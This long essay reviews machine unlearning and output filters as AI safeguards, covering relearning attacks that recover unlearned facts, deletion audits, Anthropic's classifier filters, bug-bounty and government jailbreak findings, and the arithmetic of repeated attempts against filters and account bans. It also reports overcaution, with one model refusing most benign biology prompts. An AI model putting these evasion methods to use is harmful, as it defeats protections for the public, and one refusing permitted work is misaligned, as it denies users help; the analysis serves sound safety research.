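recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies taken on the held-out group. Suppose the original model answers 126 of the 157 held-out questions correctly, and the unlearned model answers 111 after retraining. The recovery rate is 111 ÷ 126, or 88%. Guessing among four options would get about 39 right, so the measure slightly flatters the attacker. Above the level of guessing, the retrained model has recovered 72 of 87 correct answers, or 83%.

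Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on facts that Llama 3 had learned in pretraining: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on incorrect answers. Among models that lost no more than 5% of their retain-set accuracy, recovery rates were at least 88% with every method. Even when they made RMU strong enough to reduce retain-set accuracy to 25%, most of the forgotten answers on the historical dates were still recoverable. They also attacked the RMU model that Li's team had published and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

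To check that the attack could find knowledge known to be present, researchers built a model in which that knowledge was hidden. They trained only the first half of the model's layers on invented birth years, until it answered 98% correctly. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the layers trained on the facts did not change. Accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

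*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the main result. Unlearning may add a single inhibitor, a mechanism that blocks the whole forget set in certain contexts. Training on a few of the blocked facts would then disable the inhibitor and bring back the rest. The paper therefore considers layered defenses, so that one failure does not restore the whole forget set.

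If each fact had its own inhibitor, though, retraining on 628 facts might leave the other 157 blocked, and the test would wrongly suggest they had been removed, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. High recovery is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge remains, but low recovery is weaker evidence that it is gone. The test also requires facts that are hard to infer from one another, so it can't easily measure a skill such as programming.

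A reader of Roger's post worried about the opposite error. Perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap of just the right shape for a little training on the novels to fill. Roger replied by asking whether anyone should trust that a person misusing the model could not exploit such a gap. This is a good reply if that person can train the model, but a weaker one if they can only use it through an API, because a gap that only training can fill may then be good enough.

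### The birthdays

One set of facts, randomly generated names and birth years, gave a different result, but only after Deeb and Roger corrected the dataset. Llama 3 could not have known these facts from pretraining, so they first taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. In the original preprint, retraining recovered these facts too. A conference reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and the researchers found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment.

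With the corrected data, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to guessing. A model that had never been trained on the invented people reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. Roger's post, written before the correction, says that no method came close to halving held-out accuracy on any dataset. This is no longer true for the birthdays, but the results for pretrained facts did not change.

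Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining, and that these are easier to reverse, but they tested only one fine-tuned dataset. If the pattern is general, tests like TOFU, where researchers also fine-tune a model on invented facts, make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining. A developer might then have a better chance of removing customer records added in a late round of training than an address the model learned from the web. The correction also makes the test more credible, since it shows the attack does not always succeed.

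### Why weak unlearning may help closed models most

Discussions of unlearning often connect it with open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limiting harmful knowledge as a proposed way to make open-weight models resist harmful fine-tuning, and reports that researchers have found this hard to do robustly. Thaker and colleagues' argument also links unlearning to open weights, since they think filters may be enough wherever users see only outputs.

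Google DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025. It uses "capability suppression" to mean changes to the model itself, including pretraining data filtering, rather than the prompts and filters around it. Its gold standard is strict removal, meaning that relearning a capability is about as hard as learning it the first time. Meeting this standard would also provide a strong defense against malicious fine-tuning. DeepMind adds that even partial progress would reduce risks, "particularly for closed models kept behind an API".

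Weak unlearning fails quickly with open weights but may still be a real obstacle behind an API, where an attacker who can only send text cannot train the model. Suppose restoring some knowledge takes one hundredth of the training needed to teach it from nothing. The unlearning fails by the gold standard, and someone with the weights can recover the knowledge by doing that small amount of training. An attacker limited to text must instead find a prompt that works against the altered weights.

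A model that has undergone unlearning might also fail differently from one that has only learned to refuse. DeepMind cites evidence that most of the effect of refusal training comes from changes to the first few tokens of a response, so a jailbreak that gets the model past its usual opening may also get it to give the rest of the answer. Unlearning that disrupts the knowledge itself could still make the later sentences less accurate.

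DeepMind says it is contested whether any published method truly removes knowledge, citing Deeb and Roger among others, and it doesn't measure how much the partial effect adds when a model is used through an API. It also distinguishes between arguing that a model is safe to deploy because it lacks a dangerous capability and arguing that it is safe because safeguards control that capability. True removal would support the first argument, but DeepMind lists current suppression methods under the second, alongside monitoring, restricted access and security for the weights.

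### Three levels of control

Siddiqui and colleagues developed this combination of safeguards into a general position in 2026. They define capability control as setting hard limits on what a model can do, which hold even when someone tries to get around them. They want developers to treat it separately from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, and users exploit this by presenting a harmful request as educational. Under a hard limit, a model must not give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever reason the user gives.

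Developers can set such limits at three levels, each with its own weaknesses.

| Level | What the developer controls | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text from which the model learns | The search misses relevant documents, or the model works out the missing knowledge from harmless ones |
| Learning | The weights, through refusal training, unlearning or training against simulated attacks | Further training reverses the change, or an unfamiliar attack gets around it |
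| System | The prompts, filters and monitors around the model | Users find wordings that get through, and anyone with the weights can discard these safeguards |

Unlearning can sometimes work from an incomplete set of examples, which makes it useful when a search of the training text has missed some. Among defenses at the three levels, filters work best when a model combines harmless facts into a harmful answer. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend using all three levels because each has different weaknesses.

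Advocates of removal also answer the objection that knowledge is too diffuse to remove without damaging general reasoning. They argue that making the knowledge harder to extract is worthwhile in itself because most realistic attackers have limited resources, even if someone with unlimited computing power and full access to the weights would still succeed.

This argument rests on the known failures of each level. Siddiqui and colleagues do not compare a complete stack with filters alone, so how often the levels fail together still has to be measured. Adding a level can also do harm. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning can make a model's existing safety mechanisms less reliable. They also see unlearning as one component of a broader system, and think it is more promising for removing particular data than for controlling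 capabilities.

### If unlearning is mostly a kind of refusal

The obvious objection to changing the weights is that current unlearning techniques may not remove knowledge. Roger, who advocates changing the weights, wrote after his experiments with Deeb that these techniques are "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". If so, unlearning adds a second kind of refusal to a model that already refuses, and weakens some of its other abilities. For example, CUT greatly reduced accuracy in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the ones it targeted.

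For knowledge from pretraining, the reply refutes the claim that a jailbroken model has no such knowledge left to output. It also seriously weakens the argument from wider access, because if a company unlearns a model today and lets customers fine-tune it next year, a few hundred training examples may bring the knowledge back. Tests on openly released weights in 2026 are also relevant.

The argument from imperfect filters is stronger. Deeb and Roger recovered facts by training the model, which the user of an ordinary API cannot do. Their result shows that the knowledge is still in the weights, but it doesn't measure how often someone can extract it with prompts alone. *JPU* (2026) suggests that people sometimes can, because it found that models still had "active jailbreak paths" after unlearning. It proposes finding these paths with varied attacks and unlearning them as well. Altering the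 weights therefore adds a second imperfect safeguard, and its value depends on how often it stops requests that the filter misses.

Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require removal, since a model could in principle resist every jailbreak while its weights still held the information. They prefer removal because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and people tend to overestimate it. A company with a closed model can run the retraining test on its own servers before release. If facts left out of the retraining return, the company knows that the model's safety depends on the filters and on nobody finding the right prompt.

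Better methods may eventually pass the test. Roger suggests training the model on so many false facts about a subject that it cannot distinguish the true ones, but the simplest version failed in the experiments, and the method could misinform users. Roger also suggests working out how training stored a document's contents and reversing the process, but has no specific proposal for doing so. DeepMind describes gradient routing, which steers unwanted capabilities into one part of the network during training so that developers can later delete that part. In simple settings, this worked better than data filtering when some harmful examples were mislabeled, but it is unknown how much it would weaken a large model's general abilities.

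The remaining option is to filter the knowledge out of the pretraining data. Roger warns that this has to work the first time, because experiments on small models only partly predict what a large one will be able to guess from the remaining text. Filtering also can't protect a model already in service, so a company that wants this protection has to plan it before training its next model.

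## The case that the purpose of removal matters as much as access

Advocates of suppression and advocates of changing the weights both judge a safeguard by whether someone can still get at the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues start with the reason for removing it. Researchers took up machine unlearning around 2016, largely to help companies honor deletion requests under European data protection law. When generative models arrived, many researchers began using the same term for keeping unwanted content out of a model's answers. Bogen and colleagues treat these as two goals that call for different methods and may have different legal standing.

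The difference is easy to write down. Let D be the training text and F the records that somebody wants deleted. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve the term for methods whose new weights θ′ match retraining without F, exactly or within a stated distance:

θ′ ~ Train(D \ F)

This is the deletion condition, whereas suppression has to meet only the earlier limit on leakage. Neither condition implies the other, because a filter can prevent all leakage without changing the weights, and a retrained model can meet the deletion condition but still produce the unwanted content.

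### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people hope unlearning will do and what its methods can do. The first is that suppression does not replace removal. If a law requires a company to take someone's records out of its training data, an output filter does not remove them. Researchers still propose suppression for this purpose. *Nullify* (2026) steers a model's activations without updating its weights, and recommends this as a practical way for providers to handle every deletion request, using roughly a tenth of the compute of gradient-based unlearning. Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher who filed a complaint about OpenAI, reports that the company at one point tried to comply with his requests by blocking the generation of data about him. He had asked what data OpenAI held on him and how it had obtained them, which blocking outputs does not reveal.

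Removal does not guarantee suppression either. CommonCanvas still draws Mickey Mouse, although its developers left unlicensed pictures of him out of the training data. They could also delete the personal photographs from which it learned his appearance, but it is hard to know where to stop. To keep a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer might remove photographs of people in Halloween costumes, then comic books, then spiders and the colors red and blue. A list long enough to remove the character would also remove a great deal that nobody objected to.

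The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one woman's records but keeps the records of similar people. A user who types in the woman's address and some demographic details may still get a correct guess about her health. The guess invades her privacy, but it doesn't show that the developer failed to delete her data.

People can also use a model's harmless answers to do harm. Someone may already have a recipe for a toxic molecule but be stuck on one reaction. If the model explains that reaction, as it would for any chemistry student, it gives them the information they were missing.

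Finally, unlearning has unintended consequences. A filter for Spiderman may also block parodies, which copyright law may permit, and other superheroes in similar colors. Changes to the weights can also damage knowledge that was meant to stay, as when RMU reduced performance on college virology.

Bogen and colleagues make conceptual arguments and do not measure how often each problem occurs. The claims about suppression and removal need only one counterexample, and CommonCanvas is a real one. The argument about downstream use applies equally to filters, altered weights and retraining, so it gives a developer no reason to choose one over another.

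### Legal duties and dangerous capabilities

The two purposes differ on nearly every question a developer would have to answer before choosing a safeguard.

| Question | Removal to meet a legal duty | Removal to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | A person, a rights holder or a regulator | The developer, or a government worried about misuse |
| What is the target? | Identified records or works | A capability that the model may have assembled from many sources |
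| Who is the adversary? | Often nobody, though an auditor may check | Someone who wants the answer and keeps trying |
| What counts as failure? | The company still holds or uses the data | A harmful act becomes easier |
| How much leakage is tolerable? | Possibly as much as from a model retrained without the data | Very little where the harm would be grave, whatever the source |
| What proof is wanted? | Evidence that the named data no longer influence the model | Evidence that determined attackers fail |

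Yoon, Jun and No point out that a model retrained without the deleted data may still answer a "forgotten" question correctly, because the same fact appears in other text the company is allowed to use. Such leakage is consistent with deletion. A model that refuses every such question would score better on a test of outputs, but would be less like the retrained model. If the question asks for a dangerous protocol, however, a correct answer is just as dangerous whether the model learned it from a deleted paper or a permitted textbook.

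Where the target can survive also depends on the purpose of removal. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, list completeness among the main checks for a privacy request, meaning that the company has dealt with every copy in scope. A record may remain in a search index, a cache or an assistant's long-term memory after it is gone from the model, and a copy that was offline during the deletion can reintroduce it. For safety, they put resistance to recovery first and describe the typical failure as a "suppressed but recoverable skill". They add that technical scores alone do not establish compliance.

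A legal duty can also mean that someone with far more access than any customer checks the deletion. Gulati and Wunder (2026) note in *Deletion You Can Check* that a regulator may hold the models from before and after a deletion, while an ordinary API user has neither. The regulator may therefore have the weights even when the public can only use the model through a closed API.

### Proof that a record is gone

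That person would need a reliable test, and Gulati and Wunder found that a common one can fail. The test compares the model's loss on deleted records with its loss on records it supposedly never saw. The result, called the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted record scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison record. At 0.5 the test can't tell the groups apart, and evaluators usually take this to mean the model has forgotten the deleted records.

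Gulati and Wunder checked the test on models whose history they knew. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 documents, then repeated the training without 200 of them. The AUC for the repeated runs should therefore have been close to 0.5. It was for academic papers, but for books it was 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen, so the test would have rejected a valid deletion. The choice of comparison books seems to have caused the low AUC, at least for Qwen, whose AUC rose to 0.523 when the researchers substituted unused books from the same pool as the deleted ones.

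They then tested three approximate unlearning methods on Llama and the academic papers, where the test had worked. To pass, a method had to bring the AUC near 0.5, shift the loss on the deleted papers at least half as far as retraining did, leave the loss on the retained papers nearly unchanged, and do little damage to the model's general quality. No version of any method passed, although some badly damaged models would have passed if judged by the AUC alone.

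This audit requires repeating the training without the deleted records. A company can do that for a modest round of fine-tuning on customer files. To do it for an address in a huge pretraining corpus, the company would have to identify every page containing the address and pay for at least some full retraining. The kind of proof that a deletion request seems to call for is therefore hardest to get for data that a model learned from the web.

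Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a provider owes such evidence to the person who made the request. Their measure is the average, over the tokens of a response, of

log p_original − log p_unlearned

where each p is the probability that the named model gives the token. If this gap is large for the requested data and small for everything else, the provider can point to it as evidence. They tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU. None managed to provide this evidence, hide from outsiders which data it had unlearned, forget the requested material and preserve the rest.

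Their remedy improves the scores by using the original model to draft each answer, measuring the gap, and rejecting drafts that look like requested data. Every answer still comes from the weights that learned from those data, so under the deletion condition the remedy is only a filter, however large the gap. The gap shows that the two models respond differently to the requested data, which could happen just as well if the second model had only learned to withhold them.

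### Why a capability resists a clean forget set

A request to delete certain files specifies what to remove, but F. Barez and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that nobody can properly specify this for a dangerous capability. They rank a particular training example as the easiest target. General knowledge is harder because many documents contribute to it, and knowledge that is dangerous only when certain people have it, such as the details of a software vulnerability, is harder still. The hardest targets are capabilities that arise when a model combines several ordinary skills, because no particular document is responsible for them.

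Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of one route for making a toxic chemical. The weights still encode the reactions chemists use every day, and the model may combine them into the same route or one that is harder to detect. The developer can add those reactions to the forget set, but each addition removes more ordinary chemistry. Barez and colleagues expect developers to have to redefine the removal target repeatedly as they discover new ways for the capability to appear.

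Removing dual-use knowledge can also make a model less safe. A model that no longer understands a class of security flaws may miss such flaws in code it reviews or introduce them in code it writes. For these reasons, Barez and colleagues expect more from unlearning in privacy and legal compliance than in capability control.

They argue this from a review of other people's work and hypothetical cases, without an experiment comparing the two uses. Identified records are easier to specify than capabilities, but not always easy to find. Bogen and colleagues give the example of someone who wants pictures of herself removed from an image model's training data. The developer must decide whether that includes family photographs, or a stranger's holiday picture with her in the background.

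A legal duty can also concern something less contained than an address. Yoon, Jun and No describe a company that trains its model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model. The company knows exactly which files it used, but their main effect may be to improve its model's mathematics in general, including on problems not in those files. A filter that blocks the copied solutions would leave the company with that whole benefit. Under the deletion condition, the model must lose whatever part of the skill a model retrained without them would lack. Testing for that requires new problems and a reference model.

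### Two cases on one closed API

Suppose a company serves a model through a closed API, with a filter that keeps a woman's address out of every response. She complains that the company used web pages about her without her consent, and asks it to delete her data. Blocking the address may do nothing about her objection, because the address is still in the training archive, the weights and the filter's list.

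The filter's copy may even make matters worse for her. They recall that Facebook once asked people to upload intimate pictures of themselves so that it could recognize and remove copies. A system like ICCU, which keeps short rules and discards the examples, would reduce what the company has to store, but a rule that protects her still has to identify her. Retraining without the pages and deleting them from the archive would answer her objection, even if the model could still guess her street from records the company was entitled to use.

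The same model knows a protocol for making a pathogen more lethal, and the same filter blocks every usable part of it. The filter is enough here because no customer can get help with the protocol and nobody has a personal claim to have it erased from the weights. Retraining without the papers that describe the protocol could well be worse, since the model might reconstruct the method from the biology it still knows. Ren and colleagues draw the same contrast, suggesting that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppressing outputs.

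It is fairly clear what a perfect filter for an address would do, but a perfect filter for the protocol is harder to define. It would also have to stop a user from collecting the protocol through twenty innocent-looking questions, and whether any one answer supplies the missing piece depends on what that user already knows. Blocking every possible piece would make the service useless for a biology course. The comparison therefore shows what kind of safeguard would be sufficient, but a provider still has to find out how close its own filter comes.

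### Where purpose decides

The purpose of removal settles the question when someone has a legal right to have named records taken out of a model. A filter can't satisfy that right because it leaves the records in the model, however few people have access and however little they can extract. Bogen and colleagues mention illegal training material, such as child sexual abuse images, as a case where removal may be necessary but not sufficient. Their argument counts equally against a developer who deletes a list of dangerous papers and calls the model safe without testing what it can still do.

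When the aim is to prevent harm, whether a filter is enough depends on who has access to the weights. The perfect filter was enough for the dangerous protocol only because the weights stayed on the company's servers. Someone who stole them could run the model without the filter, so the company would need protection in the weights themselves. The purpose of removal therefore determines how much access matters, which is a great deal for a dangerous protocol and hardly at all for a duty to delete.

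Many requests fall between these cases, and for those the position mostly amounts to advice to read the duty closely. Knowing that a request is a privacy complaint, for example, is not enough to determine the remedy. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority about inaccurate outputs concerning a man it represented. Deleting accurate records about him would not obviously stop a model from inventing things, and Yoon, Jun and No warn that removing information can make invention more likely. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that output suppression often seems to be what the parties really care about, which brings them closer to Thaker and colleagues than their list of mismatches suggests. They leave policymakers and regulators to decide whether approximate removal can stand in for retraining, and they set no threshold for a reasonable effort.

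A single request can also have both purposes. The woman may object to the company's use of her data and also be hiding from a violent former partner. She then needs her address kept out of the model's answers today, which a filter can do almost at once, and permanently deleted from the company's records. If the filter works by matching her address, deleting the company's last copy of it would disable the filter, so she may have to choose between deletion and protection.

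## How well suppression holds when users can only send queries

Thaker and colleagues defended the use of guardrails when users ask ordinary questions and do not adapt to get around them. A company that sells access to one of the most capable models can't assume that all its users will behave this way. Help with a cyberattack is worth money, so some people will keep rewording a refused request for as long as their accounts stay open. By late 2026 the largest services had safeguards designed to stop these people, and outsiders had spent thousands of hours trying to get past those safeguards.

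### How a service blocks a request in late 2026

In August 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reviewed developers' defenses in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*. The review covers five practices and has no separate heading for post-hoc unlearning. Pretraining data filtering and further training shape the model itself, monitoring and access control apply to the service around it, and evaluations before release inform decisions about how to deploy it.

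Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released to the public in September, describes the model's cybersecurity filter. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. Flagged conversations go to a second language model trained to recognize harmful exchanges. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the request. On most of Anthropic's products, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers blocked requests.

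To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then repeatedly added new attacks that automated programs had found. It gave extra weight to long tasks, in which the model works by itself as an agent, because widespread abuse depends on them.

Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits help with ransomware for everyone. It also blocks penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses), because an authorized tester and a criminal may type the same words. The other two groups are finding flaws that other tools can already find, which is lower risk, and debugging, which is harmless. The classifiers deliberately block some requests from these two groups as what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", so a request must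 look clearly safe to get through.

Other safeguards work more slowly. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default to look for attacks that can't be detected from a single exchange, including those spread over many requests. A provider that finds an attack can close the account. Providers can also relax the filters for customers whose identity and work they have checked.

### One model, two products

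Anthropic's announcement of the current versions, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Li and colleagues had suggested giving the public an unlearned model and approved users the original. Anthropic divides users the same way without altering the weights for either group.

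The filters hold back a lot of capability. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 has identical weights, but its classifiers fired consistently across all of the cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic says it performs almost exactly as well on them as Opus 4.8, the model that answers in its place. Opus 4.8 thus serves as the retrained model in the proof about identical outputs, but the match covers only capability tests. A user who searches for a wording the classifiers miss may still reach the stronger model.

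*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a biology exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. Of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. They gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic had concluded in September that the previous version could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. The filter therefore withholds real help, although its failure would not give every user a working weapon.

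The public loses very little outside the filtered subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Within the filtered subjects, users may get an answer from a weaker model. Fable 5.2 sends flagged biology questions to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8.

Approved access can also be partial, since someone who needs restricted help in one field may not need it in another. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists the model without its biology and chemistry filters but with its cybersecurity filters still on.

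### What the testers got through

Fable's filters follow a design that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers, because the training examples come from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a version of this design on automatically generated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increasing compute by 23.7%. In a public contest soon afterwards, four participants got past all eight levels of questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced the two-stage design and reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

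Fable 5, the first public model in this series, faced a larger test before its release in June 2026. Participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. According to SC Media, they found no universal jailbreak, but two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks. A separate team tried for 20 hours to get Opus 4.8 to produce ransomware behind Fable's safeguards and failed.

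Anthropic also reports that an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none of them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and the models resisted most attempts.

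Long conversations give an attacker more chances. Anthropic ran an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could restart or rewind whenever the service blocked it. The tasks were mostly simple, some as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

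Government testing was less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Finding them was getting harder, though. For biological misuse, the expert time required rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute also made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window. Anthropic says that nobody can completely prevent such jailbreaks, and that the goal is to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

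Shortly after the model's launch, SecurityWeek reported an alleged jailbreak, which Anthropic disputed. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government restricted foreign access to the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

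The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. It did not have to alter the model's weights. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no figures from those tests.

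Most of this evidence comes from the company that sells the model, and bounty participants have less to gain than a criminal gang. Even so, the results are far better than those of the 2024 filters, which failed when someone combined two questions. In September, Anthropic described jailbreaking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

### A thousand tries

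A filter that lets through 0.1% of harmful requests sounds nearly airtight. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000. A user could easily make 5,000 attempts with a program that rewrites and resubmits requests, if nobody stopped it.

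The Fable 5 bounty implies a much lower rate. Two successes in 100,000 attempts is 0.002%, which gives a 2% chance of a leak in 1,000 attempts and a 50% chance in about 35,000. None of the attempts produced a universal jailbreak, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.003%. These figures are rough because the 100,000 attempts mix beginners with experts, and a good expert's rate could be much higher than the average.

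Closing accounts changes the calculation. Let p be the chance that an attempt leaks, and c the chance that an attempt which fails gets the account closed. The chance that an account produces a leak before it closes is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) · c)

With p at 0.1% and c at 5%, this is about 2%. An account lasts for about 20 attempts on average, so the attacker needs around 50 accounts to get back to a 63% chance. How much bans help therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account. Setting up fifty free accounts is a nuisance, but almost no one could set up fifty if each required a verified company.

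A provider cannot simply close every account that triggers a filter. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions at launch. Suppose a filter flags 5% of sessions, one session in 100,000 comes from a dangerous user, and the filter catches all of those. Then only one flag in 5,000 comes from a dangerous user, and the rest come mostly from students, programmers and security staff. The wider the safety margin, the weaker a single flag is as evidence of a dangerous user. Monitoring over 30 days helps because a pattern of flags is better evidence, but by then the service may already have leaked the answer.

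Independence is the other weak assumption. Suppose one technique in 1,000 always works and the others never do. The average leak rate is still 0.1%, but someone who picks a technique at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success, instead of 63%. In general, if p varies between techniques and the attacker stays with one,

1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])ⁿ

where E is the average over techniques. Correlated failures thus make a first leak less likely for a given average rate. An attacker who tries a different technique each time gets no such handicap.

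After the first leak, correlation between attempts helps the attacker, because a technique that worked once will probably work again and anyone can share it. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, a project that needs 20 forbidden answers would take about 20,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 accounts at 20 attempts each. With a universal jailbreak that never fails, the same project takes 20 requests. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each request, a single account gets through all 20 about 36% of the time. If the technique hides requests from the monitor as well as the filter, the account may never be closed.

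This is why testers search for universal jailbreaks, why finding two narrow ones in 100,000 attempts is reassuring, and why fast repair matters. A provider can retrain its classifier to end everyone's use of a technique, as Anthropic did in June, but only if it learns of the technique in time.

### Harmless questions

A filter can leak less by blocking more, so its leak rate means little without its rate of wrongful refusals. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, measures both with a benchmark called BioTIER. Biologists wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers: topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, risky research that only verified scientists should get help with, and benign or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. A good service open to the public refuses the first two tiers and answers the third.

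Until recently, such tests assessed a service only around the time of its release. SecureBio repeated the test on the same models and reported the results in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 to November 5, 2026 | Steady at about 99% | 37.3%, then 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October to early November 2026 | 88.5%, then about 80% | Steady at 97% to 99% |
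| Gemini 3.1 Pro, in an earlier rerun | 46%, then 74% | Little change |

Opus 5.5 has safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's. In late October it refused nearly two thirds of the benign and borderline prompts. A week later it refused 43% of them, while the number of hazardous prompts it blocked hardly changed. The earlier setting had therefore refused many more benign and borderline prompts for almost no gain in safety, at least on this benchmark. Anthropic had made a similar correction to Fable 5 in August, when its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions.

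Grok 4.7 answers nearly every harmless question but also one hazardous prompt in five, and it got worse over a month. In both Grok and Gemini, the change came from blocks by the service around the model. Gemini's refusals changed from polite replies by the model to blocks by a classifier, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter.

BioTIER uses a fixed list of prompts, so it measures how a service responds to people who simply ask. A determined attacker would succeed more often than these refusal rates suggest. Its main lesson for suppression is that a provider can repair a filter in a week and can weaken one just as fast, without telling anyone. Changes to the weights, by contrast, last until the next model. Customers, regulators and insurers who rely on a filter therefore need repeated measurements, because the results published at launch may no longer apply.

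### Whether altered weights do better at the same access

If current filters leak, unlearning might still be the better safeguard against someone who can only send text. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested this in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* with an unusually weak attacker, who sees only the model's answers and can only ask for the same fact in different forms, using plain language and without optimizing prompts.

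The facts were about 200 famous people, and the models had learned them in ordinary pretraining. The researchers applied each unlearning method to Llama 3 8B and a similar model from Mistral, then tested the forgotten facts with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and questions that required the answer one character at a time. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell compared with the original model. The results for Llama were as follows.

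| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | One character at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| Negative preference optimization | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Concept redirection | 71% | 60% | 24% | 29% |

Training the model to say "I don't know" was the most effective of the three established methods on direct questions, the format used in its training. It had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions, because the model had learned to refuse one question format but still knew the answers. The model also refused too widely, and the probability of correct answers to direct questions about people it was supposed to remember fell by 48%. Gradient ascent trains on ordinary text and carried over well to fill-in-the-blank questions. But it suppresses particular tokens, which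 weren't needed when the answer was the letter of an option or a string of single characters.

Ye and colleagues propose concept redirection, which makes one small change to a layer of the model so that, for example, the internal representation of Stephen King turns into that of Donald Trump. A question about King then retrieves facts about Trump. The change takes seconds and did the least damage to other knowledge, lowering correct answers about other people by at most 8% on Llama. However, it makes the model give users false information with no sign of uncertainty, and it reduced the probability of a correct multiple-choice answer only from 71% to 54%.

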